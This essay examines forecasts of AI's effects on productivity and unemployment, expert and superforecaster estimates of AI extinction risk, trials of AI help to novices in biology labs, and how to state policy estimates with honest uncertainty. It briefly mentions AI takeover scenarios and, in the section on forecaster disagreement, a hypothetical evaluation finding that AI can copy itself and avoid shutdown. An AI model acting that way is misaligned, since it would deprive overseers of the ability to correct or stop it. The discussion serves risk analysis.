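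US labour productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year in the five years to 2025, and total factor productivity by about 1 percent, according to Karger and colleagues. The labour productivity figure is close to the average since 1947. In February 2026, the National Bureau of Economic Research published a survey of about 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80 percent reported no change in sales per employee over three years. Most of their firms were using AI.

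Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on the question asked. In the executives' survey, the share rose from 61 to 71 percent. US Census Bureau figures, reported by Fortune in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), put it at about a quarter of all businesses and above 60 percent in computing and publishing. Part of the difference is that the Census counts each business equally, and most are small. Filippucci and colleagues add that national surveys differ in the purposes and periods of AI use they cover. These researchers count only firms that use AI in their core business, because a firm where someone occasionally drafts an email with a chatbot won't gain much.

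Arnon cites a survey in which 26 percent of workers used generative AI at work in late 2024, slightly ahead of earlier technologies at the same age. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that by the third quarter of 2026, 53 percent of US employees used AI at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it every day. Profits show the same gap between trying AI and depending on it. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported that AI had any effect on operating profit, no more than in the previous survey.

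Spending on AI has grown faster than forecasters expected. Superforecasters thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that they had passed $100 billion by July. Customers evidently think the products are worth paying for. But this revenue equals only about 0.3 percent of US GDP, and part of it comes from outside the United States.

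### What a missing effect can show

Most of the effects economists have predicted would not be visible in national statistics, even if they were happening. Suppose that productivity growth varies by about one percentage point from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. The average over $n$ years then has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n}$ points, and an effect has to be about twice that size to be detectable. An effect of $d$ points a year therefore takes about $(2/d)^2$ years to detect. Detecting Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points would take nearly nine years, and detecting Acemoglu's 0.07 points would take about eight centuries. A jump of three points would be detectable within a year.

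Ordinary growth in 2026 is good evidence that explosive growth has not begun, but it can't show whether Acemoglu's forecast is more accurate than Aghion and Bunel's, because the effects forecast for the first few years can be too small to detect in growth data. Arnon, for example, expected AI to add just 0.01 percentage points to total factor productivity growth in 2025.

Seeing no clear effect of AI in the economic data by the end of 2026 would be only weak evidence about the 2030s. A forecaster might give equal probability to three views: that AI will have a large effect by 2026, only after 2030, or never. Suppose the chance of seeing no clear effect by the end of 2026 is 10 percent on the first view, 95 percent on the second and 98 percent on the third. After seeing no effect, the forecaster should give the three views about 5, 47 and 48 percent. The first view is now unlikely, but the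 chance of a large effect at some point has fallen only from 67 to 52 percent. Someone in 1900 who concluded from the factory figures that electricity would never matter would have mistaken evidence against an early effect for evidence against a later one.

The data so far have hardly changed the odds of a delayed boom relative to no boom, because either way AI would have little visible effect in 2026. People who expect a boom often explain disappointing numbers by comparing AI to electricity, whose gains came slowly. Analysts could distinguish a delayed boom from no boom sooner by looking where AI use is heaviest. Most computing firms already use AI, so if their output per worker has not grown faster by 2028 or so, that will be much stronger evidence against a large effect than the national average is now.

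## Estimates of AI catastrophe, where no past case is close

Forecasters of growth and jobs can debate whether AI resembles electricity, but there is no comparable case for estimating the chance that AI will kill everyone. Humanity has never gone extinct and has never shared the world with machines more capable than people. Forecasters' estimates of this chance often differ by a factor of a hundred, even among people who spent months discussing the question together.

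### How far apart the estimates are

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants mostly expected slower AI progress than occurred, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Estimates also varied within each group, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, and another quarter said 0.25 percent or less. A quarter of the superforecasters said at least 1 percent, while the lowest quarter gave figures too small to see on a graph.

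Few participants changed their minds despite the rewards for persuasion, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological threats and nuclear weapons. This suggests the estimates partly reflect a general view of how dangerous the world is.

Track records haven't helped to choose between the views. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-run risk and found that the correlations were all close to zero.

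The tournament's experts weren't a random sample either. About 42 percent had been to an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and that movement takes extinction from AI unusually seriously. About half the experts dropped out, and one commenter on the announcement suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

The wording of a question can affect estimates even more. In a related survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") estimated the risk of extinction to be about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A member of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities, but the institute hadn't tested this. If the effect on AI experts were even a thousandth as large, it would exceed the gap between the two medians.

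### Past cases that somewhat resemble AI

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff 2023) tries to build reference classes for superhuman AI, and gives the most weight to the arrival of a species more capable than its neighbours. About half of all species of large animals died out soon after humans reached them, which suggests a 50 percent chance of extinction for a species that encounters a more capable one.

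But humans are one of several clever species. Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other great apes, so he also averaged the human total over all eight living great ape species, which gives 6 percent. Averaging over about 450 primate species gives 0.1 percent. All three figures are based on the same extinctions and differ only in whether the analyst treats the newcomer as a human, an ape or a primate.

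Another class consists of inventions that people once feared might end humanity. None has, so Freitas-Groff used a variant of Laplace's rule that adds half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure to the record. After $n$ such inventions without an extinction, the chance that the next one causes extinction is $0.5/(n+1)$. That is about 6 percent if the analyst counts seven inventions and 0.6 percent for 80, which are roughly the ends of his range. The estimate depends almost entirely on how many past inventions the analyst considers frightening.

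The table shows some of his estimates for the first fifty years of superhuman AI. The last row is about the share of resources a newcomer takes, not about extinction.

| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species lost after a more capable species arrives | 0 | 67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
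| Inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Products with a serious defect | Almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Resources taken by a newly capable species | Almost 0 | 50% | 6.0% | 0.014% |

In the last row, where the estimates run from 50 percent to less than one in ten billion, the arithmetic mean is more than 400 times the geometric mean. The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the largest estimates. The geometric mean in effect averages the estimates' orders of magnitude, so one tiny estimate can lower it a lot.

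Three of Freitas-Groff's measures are enough to show the effect. Humans use about half of all land. Divided by 450 primate species, that is 0.11 percent. Humans and their domesticated species also make up 0.016 percent of the world's living matter by weight, which comes to 0.000036 percent when divided by 450. The two means of these three numbers are

$$\frac{0.5+0.0011+0.00000036}{3}\approx17\%$$

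$$\sqrt[3]{0.5\times0.0011\times0.00000036}\approx0.06\%$$

Dropping the smallest number raises the arithmetic mean from 17 to 25 percent, but it raises the geometric mean about fortyfold, to 2.4 percent. (Freitas-Groff also weighted his estimates and averaged odds instead of probabilities, which makes little difference for numbers this small.)

The arithmetic mean is better if an analyst thinks each estimate has some chance of being right, because it gives the expected share. The geometric mean is better when several people have made noisy guesses at the same quantity and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. These estimates are closer to the first case, since they come from rival ideas about what AI resembles.

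Across all the classes for extinction, the arithmetic mean is about 4 percent and the geometric mean about 0.03 percent. An analyst could come out above the AI experts' median or below the superforecasters' median depending on which average they used. Freitas-Groff's full range is from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He concluded that most of his classes don't support a probability of doom above 50 percent, but that concern about AI isn't purely speculative. He also warned that the work was rough, and it contains at least one mistake, an average of 30.5 percent for a class whose lowest estimate is 34.3 percent.

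### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't use probability estimates of AI catastrophe. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a forecaster can justify a probability in only a few ways.

One way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe is to count similar past cases. This works well for car insurers, whose estimates might change by only 20 percent or so if they used a different set of drivers. For extinction from AI, the possible comparisons are animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor say we can't learn from any of them whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

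A forecaster can also use a theory to estimate the risk of something nobody has seen, such as an asteroid destroying a civilisation. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and physicists can estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. There is no similar theory of technology and government for estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe.

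Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can support an estimate only with a good track record. But a good record on elections wouldn't convince anyone that aliens will land next year. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a track record is almost no evidence of how well a forecaster judges very rare events, even when forecasts of those events can be scored.

### The two forecasters

They illustrate this last point with two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, but never goes below 1 percent, so G would give 1 percent to a one-in-a-million event.

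F is better, but their scores barely differ. The two behave differently only when the true probability is below 1 percent, which is the case for one event in a hundred. F's average advantage under the logarithmic score is about 0.0025 points on those events and 0.000025 points across all events.

Luck meanwhile moves each individual score by a few tenths of a point. Averaging over $N$ forecasts shrinks the effect of luck to roughly $0.3/\sqrt{N}$, which falls to the size of F's advantage only when $N$ is around a hundred million. The Brier score barely distinguishes 1 percent from 0.0001 percent, so F's advantage there is about 0.0000003 points and the number of forecasts needed is around a trillion. (These are Narayanan and Kapoor's orders of magnitude. A fuller calculation gives about two billion and two trillion for a 95 percent chance that F comes out ahead.)

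The problem is worse in this example than it has to be, because F and G forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic score. If all the questions concerned events with a true probability below 1 percent, about 1,100 would be enough.

A forecaster who says 1 percent when the truth is one in a million is even easier to catch. Across 300 independent questions, that forecaster expects three events. If the 1 percent estimates were right, the chance of no events would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 percent, so 300 uneventful questions would be good evidence of overestimation. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of error "empirically undetectable", which is too strong.

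The organiser of a forecasting tournament could ask about 300 rare events, such as coups in stable countries or large volcanic eruptions. But a forecaster could be excellent at predicting those and hopeless at predicting human extinction from AI. The point about elections and aliens is harder to answer than the one about sample sizes.

### Reasons the estimates might be too high

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published numbers are too high, because people often enter AI research believing that AI will change the world, and because forecasting communities overlap with groups that worry about extinction. Both reasons are plausible, and the tournament's 42 percent figure is consistent with them.

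Their third reason is about incentives. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, while one who gives a rare event too high a probability is penalized very little. They conclude that an uncertain forecaster does best to report the high end of the range.

Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the average of the probabilities they consider possible, weighted by how likely they think each one is. If someone thinks the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 2 percent or one in a million, their best answer is about 1 percent. A person with those beliefs should expect a catastrophe in about one such case in a hundred, so 1 percent isn't inflated, even though the geometric mean is only 0.014 percent. A minister comparing costs and benefits would also need the 1 percent figure.

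### Replies from the defenders of forecasting

Defenders of forecasting reply that refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the judgment. Suppose a safety rule costs 1 billion pounds and removes a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would do 10 trillion pounds of damage. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of the catastrophe is above

$$\frac{1}{0.1\times10{,}000}=0.1\%$$

A minister who rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower than that. The decision limits the combinations of probability and effectiveness that the minister can consistently believe in. It doesn't reveal an exact probability, because the minister might have other reasons, such as doubting that the rule would work or thinking it unfair to those who would pay.

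Narayanan and Kapoor hint at a number in their own essay. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that this is about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which implies a threshold near 0.015 percent.

Another reply is that disagreements are easier to see when people state risks as numbers. Two officials can both call a risk "low" when one means 5 percent and the other one in a million. They may not discover the difference until they have to agree on a budget.

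Defenders also point out that forecasters can be scored on nearer events, such as whether AI acquires some dangerous ability by 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such forecasts are useful. But a good score on them may be weak evidence of who is right about extinction, given the tournament's near-zero correlations. Those correlations could change when more of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030.

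### What divides the concerned from the skeptical

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why people disagree so much. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), it recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were skeptical. All of the concerned participants were experts in relevant fields, and nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, writing forecasts and talking on video calls. They forecast the chance of an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

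The median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent among the concerned participants and rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent among the skeptics. The participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited increased attention to AI risk from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4, a reason from outside the project.

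They also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, the institute expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5 percent.

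An example from the study helps to explain why even a good question does so little. Take a skeptic who puts the risk at 1 percent and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that some alarming event will happen by 2030. If it happens, the skeptic goes up to 3.4 percent, and if it doesn't, down to 0.4 percent. The average is still 1 percent:

$$0.2\times3.37\%+0.8\times0.41\%\approx1\%$$

The skeptic considers tripling an estimate a large change and thinks it unlikely to be needed. Even if tripled, the skeptic's estimate would be far below 20 percent.

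Despite the gap between their headline numbers, the two groups disagreed mainly about timing. Both gave a roughly 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40 percent chance, and the skeptics a 30 percent chance, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected this by 2450.

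They also disagreed partly about which reference class to use. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large animals when humans arrived.

The gap in probabilities may matter less for policy than it seems. One skeptic wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1 percent chance that most of humanity would die as to a 25 percent chance. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million could reasonably disagree with both.

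### Confident low estimates

If there are no similar cases, no theory and no relevant track record, an estimate of 0.0001 percent is as badly supported as one of 20 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave the reasons for underestimation out of their essay. They argue that only people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their numbers.

That is a defensible rule about who has to make the case in a democracy, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small. The rule also doesn't support their claim that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader asked in the comments whether uncertainty applies to both sides. It does, and the claim that restrictions would increase the risk needs evidence just as much as the claim that they would reduce it.

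Humanity's survival so far is good evidence about the risk from asteroids and volcanoes, which have threatened people throughout human history. Some people also cite it to defend a low probability of AI catastrophe. It can't support a confident estimate of what would happen if machines were more capable than humans, because they never have been.

The superforecasters' reputation doesn't settle the matter either. Narayanan and Kapoor say that superforecasters' estimates deserve weight if anyone's do, because trained forecasters tend to beat subject experts. The tournament's first results didn't show that advantage, least of all on AI.

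A very low estimate is easier to defend when it rests on a specific obstacle that someone can check. Some of the skeptics thought there was such an obstacle, because killing every human being would remain very hard even for an advanced AI. Few people have tested that claim.

### Measuring AI's help with biological misuse

For a few routes to catastrophe, researchers can measure one of the steps. Many people worry that AI could help an untrained person cause an epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) collected estimates from 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

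Most participants thought AI wouldn't do that well on the test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers meant the risk was already about five times their baseline. But a model that does well on a test may not be able to help a beginner in a laboratory, and the experts were guessing at the connection.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that connection directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In summer 2025 they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and the leading AI models. After eight weeks, 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) had completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

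Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict the result.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters came closest to the result, although the samples were too small to show reliably that they were better than the experts. Most forecasters expected AI to help more than it appeared to. The forecasters who answered again after seeing the result lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

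That small change was about right, because the trial was less decisive than its headline result suggested. So few people finished the tasks that the 95 percent interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate. The trial clearly rules out the forecast that 27 percent would succeed with AI, but not the possibility that AI doubled people's chances, which is roughly what the forecasters had expected. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36 percent of the time.

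There were also signs of a modest benefit. People with AI tended to get further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that, on tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with AI did significantly better than those with only the internet.

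The trial can't show how much help later models give. Four new leading models came out while it was running, as one of its senior authors wrote for METR (2026). Better models might not change much if the novices failed mainly because they lacked practical skill, but they could help a great deal if the novices failed because the AI gave them bad advice.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations with the AI and found a lot of bad advice. The mid-2025 models made important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and they handled poorly written questions less well. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to the models people use now, though a new trial might still not find a large effect.

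The trial also provides little evidence about how much AI helps trained scientists. It may understate the help a determined beginner could get, since 40 percent of the participants with AI never showed it a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters expected about 7 percent of people with AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. Forecasts of AI progress have often been too low, and these imply only slow improvement. A repeat would test them, but researchers would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as in 2025, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6 to 12 percent.

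## Writing a policy estimate that matches its evidence

Analysts often know how uncertain an estimate is but leave that uncertainty out of the sentence a minister reads. The economist Charles Manski calls this "incredible certitude", meaning more certainty than the evidence supports. One of his examples is a 2017 estimate by the US Congressional Budget Office that a health bill would reduce federal deficits by $337 billion over ten years. Manski (2018), in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, notes that the office admitted it was hard to predict how insurers, employers and patients would react, but gave no range for the estimate.

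Manski suggested publishing a low and a high figure, with a 10 percent chance that the result falls below the low one and a 10 percent chance that it exceeds the high one. An analyst could do the same for a forecast about AI.

### Six kinds of incredible certitude

Manski (2011), in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, described six kinds, and all of them occur in debates about AI policy:

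- A conventional certitude is a number that people generally accept although it may be wrong. METR's estimate that an AI model could handle 12-hour software tasks becomes one when people repeat it without its interval, 5.3 to 66 hours.
- Dueling certitudes are firm predictions that contradict each other because they rest on different assumptions. The claims that 47 percent and 9 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation are an example.
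- Conflating science and advocacy means choosing assumptions to reach a conclusion picked in advance. A union that wants to tax AI could assume that 60 percent of the economy is exposed to it, while a trade body that opposes the tax could assume 20 percent. Serious papers have used both figures.
- Wishful extrapolation stretches a finding to cases it doesn't cover. Geoffrey Hinton did this when he went from progress in image recognition to the end of radiology training.
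- Illogical certitude comes from an error in reasoning, such as "AI hasn't raised unemployment yet, so it never will".
- Media overreach is premature or exaggerated reporting, as when a headline turned Mustafa Suleyman's "most" tasks into "all white-collar work".

Manski also describes researchers who avoid an uncertain answer by answering a different question. For example, a minister who asks how AI will affect jobs might receive an AI system's exam score, which may be accurate to one decimal place but doesn't answer the question.

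### Who gains from strong claims

Economists often told Manski that they were responding to incentives. Consultants, for example, believed that clients wanted a single number, and a former director of the Congressional Budget Office expected Congress to be very unhappy if the office expressed uncertainty about its predictions. Manski found little evidence for the common excuse that the public can't cope with uncertainty, since people vary widely in how they handle it. He accepted that agreeing on a single number can simplify a decision, but the decision may be worse if the number is wrong.

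AI companies have a commercial motive to make strong claims, because investors and customers pay for systems that can do professional work. That motive is a good reason to check their claims, but it doesn't make the claims false. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned about mass unemployment in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) after spending the day on stage promoting his company's AI. Critics accused such companies of hype. But Amodei also suggested a tax of perhaps 3 percent on the revenue from AI models, which he said was not in his economic interest.

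Anthropic's staff don't all make the same claim. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* that Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment.

Campaigners can raise money more easily by warning of a disaster than by warning of a 5 percent chance of one. Critics of the industry are also tempted to exaggerate, because calling a claim nonsense attracts more readers than calling it unlikely.

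Reporters also make claims stronger as they pass them on. Axios used the word "bloodbath" in its headline but did not quote Amodei using it. A year later, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described the bloodbath as something Amodei had warned of. Amodei had said that unemployment *could* reach 10 to 20 percent. In Wladawsky-Berger's December 2025 summary of the debate, some industry leaders were predicting "at least" that much.

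### Turning the warning into a question

On 28 May 2025, Axios reported Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. He gave no probability, so even if unemployment is still 4 percent in 2030, nobody will be able to show that he was wrong to say it could happen.

An analyst can replace the warning with a question with a definite answer: will the US unemployment rate reach 10.0 percent in any month from June 2025 to May 2030, with AI automation causing more than half of the rise?

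The analyst also has to say which data will settle the question. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people as unemployed if they have no job, are available for work and have recently looked for it. The bureau didn't collect the figure for October 2025 because of a government shutdown, so the analyst needs a rule for missing months. The bureau also revises its figures. It first put unemployment in October 2009 at 10.2 percent and later lowered this to 10.0, which only just meets the threshold. The simplest rule is to ignore missing months and use the figures published at the end of 2030.

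Deciding the cause is harder. The analyst could name a panel of economists in advance and accept the majority's answer. The panel would need instructions for awkward cases. For example, if investors stopped paying for data centres and a recession followed, AI would have contributed to unemployment without replacing any workers.

The unemployment rate also misses people who stop looking for work. It fell to 4.0 percent in November 2026, but Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labour force shrank by about 178,000 that month. The analyst should therefore forecast a second measure, such as the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job. Using that age group avoids mistaking retirement for job loss.

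Amodei also described a possible future in which "20% of people don't have jobs", which is not the same as 20 percent unemployment. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), 59.3 percent of the population it covers had jobs in November. About 41 percent therefore already had no job, and most of them were not looking for work.

### Counting past episodes

The monthly figures in the Rhode Island Department of Labor and Training's *United States Labor Force Statistics* (2026) go back to 1978 and show three episodes of unemployment at or above 10 percent.

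| Episode | Months at 10% or more | Peak | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1982 to June 1983 | 10 | 10.8% | High interest rates, to bring down inflation |
| October 2009 | 1 | 10.0% | Financial crisis |
| April to July 2020 | 4 | 14.8% | Pandemic |

There were no such episodes between 1948 and 1977. *(Unadj) Unemployment Rate*, a table of the bureau's annual averages, gives 8.5 percent in 1975 as the highest for those years. That makes three episodes in nearly 79 years. If they arrive at random at that average rate, the chance of at least one in a five-year period is

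$$1-e^{-5\times3/79}\approx17\%$$

The estimate depends somewhat on how the analyst counts. If the figure for October 2009 had been 9.9 percent, there would be two episodes and the chance would be 12 percent. The analyst could also check every five-year period in the record, starting a new one each month. Of these 888 periods, 192 (22 percent) include a month at 10 percent or more.

None of the three episodes was due to new technology. The record therefore covers 79 years without an episode of unemployment caused by technology, and Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of $5/85$, or about 6 percent, of one occurring over five years.

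Neither figure is an answer to the question about AI. The 17 percent is a forecast of recessions, financial crises and pandemics, any of which could happen without AI playing a part. The 6 percent is about technology, but most of the 79 years provide very little evidence about AI that can do office work, because no such AI existed then. The figure also depends on the imaginary success that Laplace's rule adds to the record.

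Both figures also cover five years, but 18 months of Amodei's period had passed by the end of November 2026. For the remaining 42 months, the same methods give about 12 percent for any cause and 4 percent for technology.

Unemployment would also have to rise a long way to reach 10 percent. It was 4.0 percent in November, so about 10 million more people would have to be unemployed. The rate rose by 5.2 percentage points between May 1979 and November 1982, and by 5.6 between May 2007 and October 2009. Since 1948, it has risen by six points within three and a half years only once, in 2020. One such rise in 79 years implies a chance of about 4 percent in any three-and-a-half-year period, so an estimate of 12 percent for a rise from any cause is probably too high if AI has no effect. An analyst might reasonably use 8 percent instead.

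### Adjusting for evidence about AI

The labour data so far lower the estimate. Unemployment was half a percentage point lower in November 2026 than a year earlier. McCrory found that it had not risen faster among workers whose jobs include many tasks that people automate with Anthropic's AI. The shrinking labour force could hide job losses, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that fewer people outside it wanted a job in November than in October, and fewer had stopped looking for work because they thought no jobs were available.

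But AI capabilities have improved faster than most forecasters expected, and hiring of young people in exposed occupations has weakened. McCrory acknowledged the weaker hiring and accepted that the outlook could change if AI begins to automate innovation.

To combine this evidence, the analyst can first estimate the chance that AI will be able to do most office work by the end of 2028, then the chance of 10 percent unemployment with and without such AI. All the inputs below are judgments, and the last column is calculated from them.

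| Case | AI can do most office work by the end of 2028 | AI-driven 10% unemployment by May 2030, if it can | The same, if it can't | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15% | 5% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Central | 40% | 12% | 1% | 5.4% |
| High | 60% | 25% | 2% | 15.8% |

In the central case, for example, the calculation is $0.4\times0.12+0.6\times0.01=5.4\%$.

The low case uses 15 percent, close to the 14 percent chance that economists gave to rapid AI progress by 2030 in the survey by Karger and colleagues. That scenario also required very capable robots, which an office doesn't need, so the central case uses a higher figure. The 60 percent is near the top of the range that Lifland and colleagues gave for the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

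The figures in the next column are much lower because firms need time to replace people, even when the technology is ready. A forecaster quoted in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* points out that employment of photographic process workers took five years to halve, although their technology was nearly obsolete. Economists expected unemployment of only 6 percent under rapid progress. Nobody has seen an economy with such AI, so the economists may be wrong, and the high case allows for that.

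The final estimate is about 5 percent, with a range from 1 to 15 percent. Writing "5.4 percent" would suggest that the inputs were measurements. Adding the 8 percent chance from other causes gives about a 13 percent chance that unemployment reaches 10 percent for any reason.

### Comparing the estimate with other forecasts

The analyst should report forecasts that disagree with the estimate. In late 2025, users of Manifold, a play-money prediction site, gave an 18 percent chance that AI would push US unemployment above 10 percent before 2030. They also gave a 36 percent chance that unemployment would exceed 6 percent in 2026, which now looks very unlikely. This one question is only weak evidence that they overestimate unemployment.

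The largest disagreement is about unemployment from any cause. The Metaculus question *Will the US unemployment rate reach 10% before 2031?* (txmerritt, 2023) is almost the same as the analyst's but allows seven more months. In November 2025, 51 forecasters put the chance at 55 percent, about four times the analyst's 13 percent.

Their answer is hard to reconcile with the site's other forecasts. In December 2026 the median forecast on the Metaculus hub was that total US employment would be only 0.5 percent lower by 2030. If the labour force stays the same size, a rise in unemployment from 4 to 10 percent would lower employment by about 6 percent. Both forecasts could be right if unemployment rose sharply and then recovered. More likely, different people answered the two questions, or they answered at different times. The analyst could still widen the range a little because of the 55 percent,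 but should not average the 55 with the 13.

Amodei might also be right about the direction and wrong about the date. The hub's median forecast for 2035 is a 4 percent fall in employment, whereas Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected growth of about 3 percent. A low estimate for May 2030 should not be used as a forecast for 2035.

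In May 2026 a panel of economists considered whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over ten years. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) reports that almost two-thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10 percent agreed, with answers weighted by confidence. The headline "fewer than one in ten economists expect AI to cause mass unemployment" would be accurate, but readers would probably assume that the rest had ruled it out.

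### Three ways to write the result

An overstated version of the finding might read:

> AI will push unemployment as high as 20 percent by 2030, the head of a leading AI company has warned. The government must act now.

This changes "could" to "will" and uses the top of Amodei's range. It also relies on his position instead of giving any evidence.

A dismissive version might read:

> Unemployment is 4 percent four years after the release of ChatGPT. Predictions of mass job losses from AI have been refuted.

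The 4 percent is correct, but Amodei's deadline is in 2030, so it counts mainly against an early effect.

A calibrated version would be longer:

> We estimate a 5 percent chance (range 1 to 15) that AI will be the main cause of US unemployment reaching 10 percent in any month before June 2030. Unemployment has reached that level three times since 1948, never because of technology. We see no clear effect of AI on overall unemployment so far, but AI is improving quickly and hiring of young people has weakened in some jobs exposed to it. The estimate depends mostly on our judgment of how fast firms would replace staff with AI. We would raise it if unemployment started rising faster in exposed jobs than in others.

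The range is next to the estimate, so anyone who quotes the sentence without the range has to cut it deliberately. The Congressional Budget Office put its caution about the health bill in a separate sentence, which was much easier to leave out. Readers of the calibrated version can also see which input to challenge. Someone who thinks firms would replace staff within months can put a higher number in the table and see how much the estimate changes.

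A few wording habits prevent most overstatement. The writer should replace "could" and "may" with a probability, or at least a range, when an outcome matters to the decision. The writer should also describe a relative fall in employment as "relative" every time it comes up. "Researchers found no clear effect" should not become "there is no effect", especially when the study was too small to detect one. If a number comes from judgment, the writer should say so in the same paragraph.

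### Preparing for an unlikely outcome

Amodei told Axios that sceptics should ask themselves what happens if the warnings are right. That question is about the size of the loss, which a minister needs to consider together with its probability.

Suppose the minister's country faces the same risk as the United States, and mass unemployment would cause 10 billion pounds of avoidable harm if the ministry were unprepared. A small plan, which might pay for a benefits system that can process claims quickly and agreements with colleges to open retraining places, costs 200 million pounds and reduces the harm to 4 billion. A large programme costs 2 billion pounds and reduces the harm to 1 billion. These figures are invented. The table gives the expected cost of each choice in millions of pounds, which is the price of the plan plus the probability of mass unemployment times the remaining harm.

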